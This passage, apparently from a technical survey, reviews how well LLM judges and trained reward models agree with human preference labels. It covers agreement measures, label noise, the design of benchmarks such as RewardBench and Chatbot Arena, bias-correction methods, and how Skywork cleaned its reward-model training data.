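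Several judges can also come to agree more with one another without agreeing more with human experts. Han and Kim had a language model rewrite the rubric clauses on which five judges disagreed most. On news summaries, the judges then agreed more with one another (Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, rose by 0.069), but their agreement with expert ratings didn't measurably change. On medical conversations and dialogue replies, the rewriting didn't clearly improve either the judges' agreement with one another or their agreement with experts.

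### What a judge's internal signals add

A language model's layers pass along vectors called activations, which may contain information that the judge's verdict doesn't reflect. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict human labels from judges' activations without changing the judges' weights. The probe does much the same job as the scoring layer of a DeBERTa reward model and also needs labelled pairs, so a judge with a probe is partly a trained evaluator.

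On LLMBar, the verdicts were right 45.6% of the time and the probe 84.6%. That gap overstates how well the probe detects quality, because always choosing the shorter response would score 79.9%. After the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probe still scored 68.6%, compared with 50.7% when they shuffled the labels. So the activations held some information about quality that the verdicts did not reflect.

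The gain depended heavily on the material. All figures are accuracies in per cent, averaged over the 50 judges where a judge is involved:

| Labelled pairs | Length alone | Verdict, both orders averaged | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96 | 68.4 | 90.7 |
| LLMBar | 80 | 45.6 | 84.6 |
| MT-Bench | 62 | 69.7 | 75.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 59 | 61.6 | 63.1 |
| JudgeBench | 52 | 54.5 | 54.8 |
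| Anthropic dialogues | 49 | 58.2 | 55.5 |

Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest a quick check before training a probe. If a classifier that uses only the lengths of the responses correctly predicts at least 75% of the labels, the probe is likely to help. The probe added 1.5 points on ordinary votes from Chatbot Arena, and it did worse than the judge's own verdicts on Anthropic's dialogues. It also gave no advantage when judges scored single answers against a rubric. These results hardly justify collecting labels to train a probe for predicting everyday preferences.

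The same labels can also train the judge itself. In one comparison, a probe raised average accuracy from 55.0% to 63.4%, while LoRA, a compact weight adjustment like Pan's DoRA, raised it to 72.4%. In another test, training all the weights of a 24-billion-parameter judge on 3,349 labels lowered its accuracy from 70.0% to 65.9%, mostly because it got worse at safety questions. A probe trained on the same labels reached 75.3%. The researchers hadn't tuned their training recipe, so this is weak evidence against full training.

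Training a judge on human preferences also worked better than adding more judges in *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of preferences about advertising in chatbot responses. A trained judge with 8 billion parameters scored 50.5 and 55.8 on the benchmark's two measures, while a majority vote of eight untrained judges scored 47.9 and 50.4.

### How generative reward models learn to judge

A generative reward model gets much more of this training and still writes out its judgement. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical method. A large model first writes an evaluation of each recorded preference pair, listing criteria, a verdict on each criterion and a final choice. The developers discard evaluations whose final choice contradicts the recorded label and train a smaller model to imitate the rest. The smaller model then writes several evaluations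 of each new pair, and reinforcement learning rewards those that end with the right choice.

The weakness of this reward is that the model chooses between only two responses. It can write a poor critique, pick the right response anyway and get full credit, as Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EnGRICH*. Chen and colleagues measured the effect on HelpSteer3, a dataset with written human feedback. Rewarding only the final choice raised the accuracy of that choice from 72.8% to 74.9%, but the accuracy of the verdicts on individual criteria fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

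Both teams therefore reward the reasons as well as the final choice. Chen and colleagues use reference rubrics during training and a separate model that checks each criterion without access to the final choice. This raised the two accuracies to 76.7% and 65.8%. The second figure doesn't directly measure agreement with people, because another language model converted the human feedback into the reference verdicts.

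*EnGRICH* starts from 12,000 pairs with human critiques and adds 48,000 with only a label. A second model lists the key points that a good critique should cover, then counts how many the judge gets right (m), leaves out (u) or gets wrong (e). The critique's score is

$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

A critique with three points right, one missing and one wrong scores 6/9, or 0.67. The judge receives this score only if its final choice is also right. Li and colleagues report that their method outperformed the comparison methods on all seven benchmarks they used.

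A generative reward model adds training on recorded preferences to a prompted judge. It can also learn to give reasons that a user can check, if the training rewards them. Writing the reasons doesn't guarantee a better choice. Chen and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model scored 87.2 on RewardBench, barely above prompted GPT-4o at 86.7 and well below a 27-billion-parameter reward model that outputs only a number, at 93.8. It led on RM-Bench, which penalises models that are swayed by style, with 75.7 against 72.5 for GPT-4o and 67.3 for the larger reward model.

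### Whether longer reasoning raises agreement

Many current models can write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compares small Qwen3 models with and without this reasoning, testing every RewardBench pair in both orders. For the 4-billion-parameter model, reasoning raised average accuracy by 10.5 points and used less than twice the computation. Adding seven worked examples to the prompt raised accuracy by 4.5 points and used about eight times the computation.

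The gain came mainly from material with a checkable answer. Accuracy rose from 77% to 96% on reasoning questions and from 60% to 79% on difficult chat, but only from 95% to 96% on ordinary chat, where there was little room to improve. On safety, the judge scored 95% with a detailed rubric and no reasoning, compared with 88% with reasoning and no rubric. RewardBench's pairs have clear winners, so these results are weak evidence of how well a judge handles close calls between two good replies.

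Longer reasoning looks less useful when judges are compared with human ratings. Rao and Callison-Burch ran three judges at high reasoning effort, which produced 41% to 180% more text than medium effort. Overall accuracy against the human labels changed by at most half a point for any judge. They did not test any judge with reasoning switched off, so the first few hundred words of reasoning may still help.

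Whether a written explanation helps probably also depends on the judge's ability. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* reports that removing the explanation made most judges less consistent on easy comparisons. On hard ones, weaker judges often got much worse, while a few of the strongest held steady or improved slightly. In Han and Kim's test on medical conversations, the benchmark's official prompt, which asks for an explanation before the verdict, produced the lowest agreement with physicians of the six prompts tested. The prompts differed in other ways, so the explanation may not be the cause.

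## How agreement with people is measured

The results so far mix percentages, kappas and correlations, and the same evaluator can look much better on one measure than on another. In Frick and colleagues' test on Chatbot Arena votes, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro picked the preferred response in only 66% of pairs, but its ranking of the 20 models that wrote the responses correlated at 0.97 with the voters' ranking.

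### Pairwise accuracy and ties

Pairwise accuracy is the share of preference pairs on which an evaluator picks the response labeled as preferred. Random guessing scores 50%. The pick can come from a higher score or a written verdict, so the measure works for both reward models and language model judges, and most comparisons between them use it.

Voters comparing two responses don't always pick a winner. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed almost 1.8 million votes on Chatbot Arena, of which 18.7% were ties and another 17.0% were for "both are bad". A test that keeps only votes that picked a winner drops more than a third of the total, including the pairs that voters found hardest to choose between.

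Frick and colleagues left ties out. The alternative is to treat a tie as a third verdict, which an evaluator gets right only by also declaring a tie. An LLM judge can do this by choosing the tie option, or by picking a different response when their order is swapped. A reward model almost never gives two responses exactly the same score, so researchers have to decide how small a gap counts as a tie, and the measured accuracy depends partly on that decision.

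In the MT-Bench study, GPT-4 agreed with people on the first of each conversation's two turns 66% of the time when ties were included and 85% when they were excluded. Two people agreed with each other 63% and 81% of the time, respectively. The judge was the same in both cases, so readers can't interpret a figure like "85% agreement" without knowing whether ties were included.

### Agreement beyond chance

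Two raters sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater picked the first response at the same overall rate but judged independently of the other. Suppose two raters agree on 70 of 100 pairs. If each picks the first response half the time, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is 0.20/0.50 = 0.40. If each picks the first response 80% of the time, chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so the observed agreement of 0.70 is barely above chance, and kappa is 0.02/0.32, or about 0.06.

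For preference pairs, kappa often adds no information beyond accuracy. If the preferred response comes first in exactly half the pairs, chance agreement is 50% however often the evaluator picks the first response, so kappa equals twice the accuracy minus one. Kappa is more useful for yes-or-no grading. If people approve 80% of responses, a judge that approves everything agrees with them 80% of the time but has a kappa of zero.

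Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement as equally bad, which makes little sense on a rating scale. Weighted kappa penalizes large disagreements more, usually in proportion to the square of the gap. Suppose a person rates four responses 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a judge rates them 2, 3, 4 and 5. Ordinary kappa is −0.23 because the ratings never match, while weighted kappa with squared gaps is 0.71. A rank correlation, which considers only the order, is 1. The most informative figure depends on what the judge is used for. A judge that always rates one point too high can still choose the best response, but it is unsuitable for applying a pass mark.

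Researchers also use rank correlation to measure how closely an evaluator's ranking of whole systems matches a ranking from human votes. They get the evaluator's ranking by adding up its verdicts on each system's responses. Spearman's correlation compares the systems' positions in the two rankings. Kendall's is the share of system pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. In the example above, Gemini 1.5 Pro's Kendall correlation was 0.905, so it put 181 of the 190 pairs among the 20 systems in the voters' order and 9 in the opposite order.

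### What wrong labels do to a score

All these measures treat the human label as correct, but people misread responses, click carelessly and miss errors. Suppose the evaluator is right with probability a and the label with probability q, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$\text{observed agreement} = aq + (1-a)(1-q)$$

If an evaluator is right 90% of the time and the labels it is tested on are right 80% of the time, both are right in 72% of cases and both are wrong in 2%, so the evaluator scores 74%. A perfect evaluator would score only 80%. Label noise also shrinks the differences between evaluators, so with these labels a real improvement of 10 points appears as 6.

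The independence assumption is doubtful, since a hurried voter and an LLM judge may both favour the longer response. Their shared mistakes then count as agreement and inflate the judge's score. The formula also assumes that every pair has a right answer. Where people have different tastes, more careful labelling won't remove the disagreement.

*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), which introduced RewardBench, gives 60% to 70% as the known ceiling on accuracy for older preference test sets, because the annotators disagreed so often. OpenAssistant's small DeBERTa model scored 76.7% on one of those sets, OpenAI's summaries. An evaluator can exceed such a ceiling because the rate at which two people agree is a reference point, not a mathematical limit.

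### The human ceiling

On MT-Bench, two people agreed with each other 81% of the time, and GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time. If every rater is right equally often and they err independently, 81% agreement means that each person is right about 89% of the time. A perfect evaluator would then agree with any one of them about 89% of the time, so GPT-4 is below the limit even though it exceeds the human figure. The limit is higher than the human figure because two raters who make mistakes will generally agree less often than one such rater and an accurate one.

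Results on specialist material are similar. For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) had 182 professionals write 1,100 tasks in law and finance, with 10 to 30 grading criteria for each. To choose an automatic judge, they had two experts and three candidate judges decide whether responses from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 101 of the tasks met each criterion. Average kappa with the experts was 0.603 for o4-mini, 0.605 for GPT-4.1 and 0.535 for Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 0.589 between the two experts.

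Two of the judges therefore agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. A second measure, which averages performance on the "yes" and "no" answers, put the experts slightly ahead of both judges, so the small differences in kappa don't mean much. The experts' low agreement with each other is more surprising, because the criteria were supposed to be objective enough for most readers to reach the same answer. These figures are for single criteria, so they don't measure how often judges and experts would choose the same response from a pair.

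In 2025, Calderon, Reichart and Dror proposed a stricter comparison called the alternative annotator test. At least three people label the same items. The test leaves out one person at a time and checks whether that person's labels or the LLM's agree better with those of the remaining people. Because LLM labels are cheaper, the LLM is allowed to do slightly worse, by a margin the researchers set in advance. It passes if, with that margin, it does as well as at least half of the people. PRBench's comparison had two experts, too few for this test.

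If a judge is to replace a human annotator, it is reasonable to require that it agree with the other annotators as well as a human would. But this standard is low when the annotators are careless, because the less they agree with one another, the easier it is for a judge to meet it.

### Standards that rise over time

People's standards also change, so some labels go out of date. Chen and colleagues studied 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose in all 14 pairs that had plenty of votes both early and late in the period, going from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

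Controlling for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts barely changed the result, so harder questions from users probably don't explain it. The rise also appeared when the researchers compared votes from the same network address over time, a rough way to track individual voters. People who joined later were harsher from their first recorded vote. Better models had most likely raised everyone's expectations.

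Choices between two responses were steadier. The stronger model's share of decisive votes fell in the first months, when there were few votes, but showed no trend in 2024. Pairwise labels therefore seem to stay valid longer than ratings or pass marks. A judge tuned in 2023 to match what people considered acceptable would probably have looked lenient by late 2024, even if its verdicts had not changed. Chen and colleagues recommend keeping some unchanged models in the test for reference. When they estimated the monthly drift from other models' pairs and subtracted it, the average rise for a model fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

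### Deliberate contrasts and close calls

Agreement depends heavily on how much the two responses differ. In *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a judge with 32 billion parameters agreed with people on 2,758 of 2,830 pairs, or 97.5%. Of the remaining 72 pairs, it contradicted people outright on only nine and called most of the others a tie.

Ma and colleagues designed the pairs so that one response was clearly better. Each question came with a rubric describing what one particular user wanted. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response to satisfy the rubric and another to avoid it. On a five-point scale for meeting the rubric, people gave the first type of response about 4.9 and the second about 1.5. When annotators objected to a response, the team regenerated it until a final checker approved it. The judge also had the rubric in its prompt. Without the rubric, even the best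 evaluator chose correctly only 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject.

By contrast, no evaluator that Frick and colleagues tested scored above 68.6% on the Arena votes. The responses came from 20 popular models. The researchers chose these models partly because developers had already trained them on preferences and their responses would be hard to tell apart. Voters did not state the criterion they used, and each pair of responses received only one vote.

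So the 97.5% figure shows that a judge can apply an explicit criterion to clear cases. Ma and colleagues then used the same judge for a harder task, scoring responses from a very small model that had no instructions to satisfy or violate a criterion. The judge may well be less reliable on that task than the 97.5% suggests.

### Where three benchmarks get their labels

RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), the benchmark from Frick and colleagues, all report accuracy, but they measure agreement with different things.

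| Benchmark and part | Size | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, four main sections | 2,985 pairs | Known contrasts, such as working and buggy code, with checks by people |
| RewardBench, prior sets | About 17,200 pairs | Mostly human preferences from older datasets |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 prompts, usually with four responses | Programs, language models and manual checks |
| PPE, human preference | 16,038 pairs | Votes from 6,120 Chatbot Arena users |
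| PPE, correctness | 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each | Answer keys and code tests |

Lambert and colleagues wanted each pair of responses to have a verifiable reason for preferring one. In the easier chat questions, the better response may come from GPT-4 Turbo and the worse one from Alpaca, a much weaker model with 7 billion parameters. Other pairs match a response rated 10 out of 10 with one rated 1. The harder section uses trick questions and pairs with similar ratings. Ordinary human preferences appear only in the prior sets section, which counts half as much as each of the other sections in the overall score, partly because its data is noisy.

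Malik and colleagues made RewardBench 2 harder by setting one correct response against three wrong ones, which lowers the score for guessing to 25%. It also means that the same evaluator would score lower than on a pairwise test. For example, an evaluator that rated the correct response above each wrong one 90% of the time, independently, would rate it above all three only 73% of the time. About 70% of the prompts came from real users and had not appeared in earlier tests, so models are less likely to have been trained on them.

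RewardBench 2 labels responses by checking them rather than by collecting votes, and language models did some of the checking. In the factuality section, two models had to agree on whether a response was accurate. In the safety section, GPT-4o applied detailed rubrics. Programs checked the formatting constraints, and people checked every mathematics item. Another section has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. In that section, a reward model has to score every right answer above every wrong one, and it gets more credit if the gap between right and wrong answers is wider than the differences among the right ones.

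In PPE's correctness part, each set of 32 responses comes from a single model, so an evaluator can't succeed by recognising which model wrote the better response, as it might on RewardBench's easy chat pairs. Frick and colleagues discarded nearly all prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses were correct. Because LLM judges can't easily compare 32 responses at once, the researchers drew five pairs from each set for them, with one correct and one incorrect response in each pair.

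### Which scores predict the results of training

Developers mostly want to know whether using a reward model in training will produce a better language model. Frick and colleagues tested this directly with nine reward models. They generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts with Llama 3.1 8B. For each prompt, they paired the response that a reward model scored highest with another from the same set. They trained a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the chosen responses more likely and the others less likely. Over six days in September 2024, Arena users cast 12,190 votes comparing the nine trained models and three unmodified ones.

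Pairwise accuracy on human votes best predicted how well the trained models did. Frick and colleagues found a correlation of 0.77 between their benchmark and the final ratings. This rose to about 0.80 when they used each reward model's results on its weakest types of prompt, perhaps because training exploits any weakness in the reward model. Correctness scores were less predictive. Spearman and Kendall correlations between system rankings had almost no predictive value, and among these leading reward models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse results.

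The finding is useful but rests on nine data points, so the 95% interval around the correlation of 0.77 is wide, roughly 0.2 to 0.95. The trained models' ratings were also close, ranging from 1172 to 1216, which means the best would win about 56% of votes against the worst. The original Llama scored 1178, ahead of four of the nine trained copies, though by less than the margin of error. Arena users supplied both the benchmark's labels and the final votes, so it isn't surprising that accuracy on the labels predicted the later votes.

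Malik and colleagues ran a larger set of tests on RewardBench 2. They used 113 reward models in best-of-N sampling, where each model chose from 16 responses to each prompt. The models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses. Most of the tasks had checkable answers, so the correlation reflects correctness more than taste.

The link between benchmark scores and results was less clear in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained a model called Tulu 3 8B with 17 different reward models. The weakest reward models led to weaker results, but results levelled off above a fairly modest benchmark score. Reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced almost equally good language models, provided the reward models came from the same line as the model being trained. Even a small difference in lineage could worsen results. Tulu and Meta's own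 chat version of Llama 3.1 start from the same base model, yet a reward model built on Meta's version gave poor results when used to train Tulu. Results also fell when the reward model had been trained on different kinds of prompt. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the recipe of a successful reward model to their own model instead of downloading the finished one.

The effect of lineage was less clear in the nine-model experiment, where a reward model from the unrelated InternLM2 family came third, ahead of one built on Llama 3.1 8B itself. The training methods may explain the difference. In DPO, a reward model only sorts a fixed set of responses, while in reinforcement learning it has to score new responses as the language model changes. These experiments did not test that explanation.

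Benchmark accuracy can also be misleading when preferences differ between users. Ma and colleagues tested six reward models and found that their benchmark predicted the results of training better than two earlier benchmarks, but its Spearman correlation with those results was only 0.37. The reward model with the lowest accuracy, about 54%, produced the second-best language model.

### Why a judge with many errors can rank systems well

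Ranking systems is easier than judging single pairs because random errors cancel out over many pairs. Suppose people prefer system X to system Y in 60% of pairs, and a judge matches their choice 66% of the time whichever system they prefer. The judge will pick X in 0.60 × 0.66 + 0.40 × 0.34 = 53.2% of pairs, which understates X's lead but still puts X ahead. With 100 pairs, the judge would rank the two systems correctly about 74% of the time, and with 1,000 pairs about 98%.

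This only works if the errors favour neither system. If Y writes longer responses and the judge's bias towards length lowers X's result by five points, to 48.2%, more data will only make the wrong ranking look more certain. Pairwise accuracy therefore can't predict exactly how well an evaluator will rank systems. In Frick and colleagues' results, an early version of Gemini 1.5 Pro matched fewer votes than Llama 3.1 70B (62.6% against 65.3%) but ranked systems clearly better, with a Spearman correlation of 0.94 against 0.86.

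In *JuStRank* (2024), Gera and colleagues had many judges, including reward models, evaluate responses from dozens of systems, and compared the resulting rankings with Chatbot Arena's. Some judges exaggerated the gaps between systems, so that a system with a modest lead among people seemed to win nearly every time. Others consistently favoured or penalised particular systems. Only this second kind of error changes the ranking, and neither kind can be detected from a judge's accuracy on single pairs.

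The measure of agreement should therefore depend on what the judge is used for. A company choosing between two chatbots can use a judge that often errs on single responses, as long as the errors favour neither chatbot. Best-of-N sampling and training use individual verdicts, so errors do damage even if they would average out over many responses.

### Correcting estimates from a judge

A small set of human labels can remove much of a judge's bias from an average, though not from single verdicts. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that epidemiologists developed for imperfect medical tests. It needs the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of good responses that it accepts, and its specificity, which is the share of bad responses that it rejects. If p is the share of responses that the judge accepts, the corrected estimate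 is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

If half of a system's responses are good, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 accepts 45% of all responses correctly and another 15% by mistake, so its acceptance rate is 60%. The formula corrects this to (0.60 + 0.70 − 1)/0.60 = 0.50. This judge overrates any system with less than 75% good responses and underrates any system with more, so weak systems look closer to strong ones than they are.

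Lee and colleagues tested the correction on Arena win rates for six early models, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and human labels for a tenth of the pairs. It reduced the bias for all six but made the estimates uncertain, with 95% intervals 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

They also compared this method with using the same human labels alone. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85 before the corrected estimate can be more precise than the plain human average. None of the seven judges tested on Arena votes reached the required level, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini reached it on AlpacaEval, an easier set.

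Another method, prediction-powered inference, makes better use of a weak judge. Researchers take the judge's average on the large set and subtract the amount by which it exceeded the human average on the labelled set. If the judge accepts 60% of all responses, and on the labelled ones it accepted 62% while people accepted 51%, the estimate is 60 − (62 − 51) = 49%. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this estimate has lower variance than the one from the medical-test formula when the labelled items are a random sample of the large set.

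A tuned version weights the judge's verdicts by how informative they are. At a weight of zero, only the human labels count, so with enough data the best weight can't do worse than human labels alone. The variance formula also shows how much the judge's verdicts can improve precision. If yes and no are equally common and the judge matches 70% of human labels, an unlimited supply of its verdicts adds as much precision as 19% more human labels would. If it matches 85%, the gain is equivalent to having almost twice as many human labels.

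The medical-test formula has an advantage when a team reuses old human labels to evaluate a new system. If more of the new system's responses are good, the formula still works as long as the judge's two error rates stay the same. Lee and colleagues show that basic prediction-powered inference becomes biased in this case. Neither method works if the judge mistakes bad responses for good ones more often with the new system than it did with the labelled responses, for example because the new responses are longer and sound more confident.

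## Which kind agrees better on general conversation

On ordinary chatbot conversations, neither kind of evaluator has a clear lead. In 2024 the best LLM judge matched human votes about one percentage point more often than the best trained reward model. A year later, several reward models with 8 billion parameters or fewer had overtaken that judge. Most of the improvement seems to have come from better training data, which may have included votes like the ones in the test.

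### Arena votes in 2024

The main comparison from 2024 uses the 16,038 Chatbot Arena votes that Frick and colleagues collected, without ties. The table gives each judge's score with the better of two prompts.

| Evaluator | Kind | Votes matched (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | LLM judge | 67.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | LLM judge | 67.3 |
| Athene-RM-70B | Trained, 70 billion | 66.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | LLM judge | 66.5 |
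| Athene-RM-8B | Trained, 8 billion | 64.6 |
| Starling-RM-34B | Trained, 34 billion | 62.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Trained, 8 billion | 62.4 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | Trained, 7 billion | 62.1 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | Trained, 8 billion | 60.6 |
| Always choose the longer response | Simple rule | 59.8 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Trained, 340 billion | 59.3 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | Trained, 8 billion | 59.1 |

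The useful range of scores is narrow, since a rule that considers only length scores 59.8% and a combination of several judges scored only 68.6%. Each score has a margin of error of a little under one point, so GPT-4o's lead over the larger Athene model is too small to matter for most purposes. Trained models differ much more from one another. Someone who chose an 8-billion-parameter reward model by size alone could have picked one that did no better than the length rule.

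Four of the benchmark's authors also worked on Athene, so its good results may owe something to their familiarity with Arena votes.

GPT-4o's lead was widest on mathematics prompts, where it matched 72.6% of votes, against 68.6% for the larger Athene model and 62.9% for the smaller one. On coding prompts, the three scored 67.7%, 66.9% and 65.2%. The mathematics result depended on the Arena-Hard judging prompt, which has the judge solve the problem first. With the AlpacaEval judging prompt, GPT-4o scored 68.2% on the same votes, about the same as the larger Athene model.

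Nemotron is by far the largest trained model in the table, yet it agreed with voters slightly less often than the length rule did. When voters had preferred the shorter response, however, it agreed with them 62.7% of the time, more than any other evaluator and well above GPT-4o's 52.7%. It seems to reward length very little, which lowers its overall agreement in a test where about 60% of voters chose the longer response.

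None of these trained models is an encoder like DeBERTa. The closest evidence for encoders is PairRM's agreement with MT-Bench's human votes, which is about five points lower than GPT-4's.

### Small reward models in 2025

In July 2025 the company Skywork AI released eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They are decoders that output a single score, and their developers trained them with the standard Bradley–Terry loss. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, report their results on the same Arena votes and on RewardBench 2:

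| Evaluator | Parameters | Arena votes (%) | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 65.3 | 61.3 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 66.6 | 64.3 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | 67.6 | 68.3 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 69.1 | 74.7 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 | 4 billion | 69.5 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 | 8 billion | 70.6 | 78.2 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 77.3 | 84.1 |
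| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.1, extra data | 8 billion | 79.8 | 86.5 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1 (earlier model) | 70 billion | 64.2 | 76.5 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | Unpublished | 67.7 | 64.9 |
| Panel of LLM judges | Many models | 75.7 | 83.2 |

On Arena votes, the 1.7-billion-parameter model matched GPT-4o and scored more than three points above a reward model with 70 billion parameters. GPT-4o was an older model by then. The panel in the last row is a harder comparison because it combines all the language models that Skywork used for labelling, including much newer ones such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. The panel scored eight points above GPT-4o, and only the two 8-billion-parameter Llama models scored higher than the panel.

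Skywork also compared some of these evaluators with its own held-out human labels. GPT-4o agreed with 74.3% of the labels, the 1.7-billion-parameter model with 71.0%, the 4-billion one with 75.6% and the 8-billion Llama model with 81.2%. The smallest of these Skywork models trailed GPT-4o even on the company's own labels.

Small differences in the table deserve little weight, partly because results for the same model can vary between research groups. Frick and colleagues measured 56.6% on the Arena votes for an earlier Skywork model with 27 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues report 60.3% for what appears to be the same model on the same votes.

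### How Skywork cleaned its training data

Skywork gathered about 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Over 99% of the pairs contained some text written by language models, and at most about a million came with human labels. Skywork kept 26 million pairs after two stages of cleaning.

The first stage started from 80,000 pairs and ran for eight rounds. Language models wrote notes on each pair that gave the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what a good response should do, and a guideline for deciding. Human annotators then corrected the notes and chose the better response. They could use search engines, run code through a language model and consult other models, but had to make the final decision themselves. Liu and colleagues call the results gold labels.

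Each round used the gold labels to find the current reward model's weak spots. Where the model disagreed with a gold label, the system retrieved up to eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool. Where the model agreed but gave the chosen response a probability p of less than 1, the system retrieved 8 × (1 − p) pairs, rounded up, so a probability of 0.6 led to four more pairs and 0.9 led to one. A group of language models labelled the retrieved pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples. The system then trained the next reward model on these labels.

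The second stage needed no more human work. The best reward model from the first stage checked the recorded label on every remaining pair, and language models reconsidered the labels it disagreed with. A pair stayed in the data if either that reward model or the language models agreed with its label, and so did a second reward model trained only on human-checked labels. About 5 million pairs passed this way without any new labelling. The experimental "extra data" model also learned from discarded pairs, with their labels reversed. People who checked samples agreed with 86% of the labels that the filter kept and 92% of those it reversed.

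Fewer than 20 annotators did the human labeling over about nine months. At the reported pace of 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, they would have produced roughly 100,000 labels, equal to less than half a percent of the final number of pairs.

These annotators followed the guideline for each pair rather than just their own tastes. They gave priority to objective and uncontroversial cases and discarded pairs they couldn't decide. The models therefore learned from cleaner and more uniform choices than Arena voters make. The models' high scores on the Arena votes are more surprising because about 95% of the training pairs are in English, compared with 55% of those votes.

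### Which parts of the cleaning helped

Liu and colleagues tested parts of the process separately, using the average score across several benchmarks. Adding 12 million uncleaned pairs to the starting data did not improve the score. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 cleaned pairs beat the best earlier open model, which has 70 billion parameters.

Much of the improvement came from human involvement. In the first round, filtering by language models alone raised the average by 0.1 points, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. Putting human-labelled examples in the language models' prompts added 0.9 points to the gain from the models alone. After eight rounds, the version with human guidance averaged 79.0, and the version without it averaged 74.2. When the labels of discarded pairs were also reversed, the guided version's average rose to 83.0, but the unguided version's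 barely changed.

Human annotators also needed help to raise the score much. The average started at 71.0 and rose to 71.4 with labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses. It reached 72.1 when annotators also had the language models' notes, and 74.2 when they had the full set of tools. Much of the benefit of "human" labels therefore came from people using software to check facts and code.

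Only one of the benchmarks in these averages consists of ordinary human votes. Most of the others test how well a model finds errors, which search engines and code checks help with. The results are good evidence that careful labelling improves reward models in general, but they don't show how much of the gain on Arena votes came from that labelling.

In a comparison of labelling methods, language models that relabelled the gold pairs without human guidance matched 75% of the labels on objective questions and 63% on subjective ones. When the prompt included similar pairs labelled by people, they matched 93% and 84%. People working without language model tools matched 81% and 76%. The gold labels came from people following guidelines that language models had drafted, so this comparison may favour the language models somewhat.

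### Why the two 8-billion-parameter models differ

In Skywork's table, the relationship between model size and agreement with Arena votes is nearly the same for Llama and Qwen3 models up to about 4 billion parameters. Agreement then rises by 8.2 points between the 3-billion and 8-billion Llama models, but by only 1.1 between the 4-billion and 8-billion Qwen3 models. The cleaned data was the same for both families, and Liu and colleagues don't explain the difference.

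The Llama model's jump appears throughout the results. On RewardBench 2's questions about following exact instructions, the Llama score rises from 45.6 to 66.2 and the Qwen3 score from 46.2 to 49.1. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, where a wrong response has the more attractive style, the Llama score rises from 67.8 to 86.5 and the Qwen3 score from 67.9 to 70.1.

Liu and colleagues also trained reward models on several other base models. The one built on Gemma 2 9B matched 76.9% of Arena votes, almost as many as the one built on Llama 3.1 8B, so the result isn't peculiar to Llama. The one built on Qwen2.5 7B matched only 66.4%. The Qwen models may be a poorer starting point for this data, or the training settings may have suited them less well. Larger models are also better at memorising text, so a jump at 8 billion parameters on every test could mean that test material had leaked into the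 training data.

Two results count against leakage as the whole explanation. The 8-billion Llama model also beat the 4-billion Qwen3 model on Skywork's private held-out labels, by 81.2% to 75.6%. And when each served as the reward for training a Llama 3.1 8B language model, the model trained with the Llama reward averaged 40.9 on four chat tests, against 38.2 with the Qwen3 reward. Memorised test answers would not help a reward model train a better language model. However, the chat tests rely on LLM judges, and neither comparison includes the 8-billion Qwen3 model, which would have been the natural choice.

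### Whether the training data contained Arena votes

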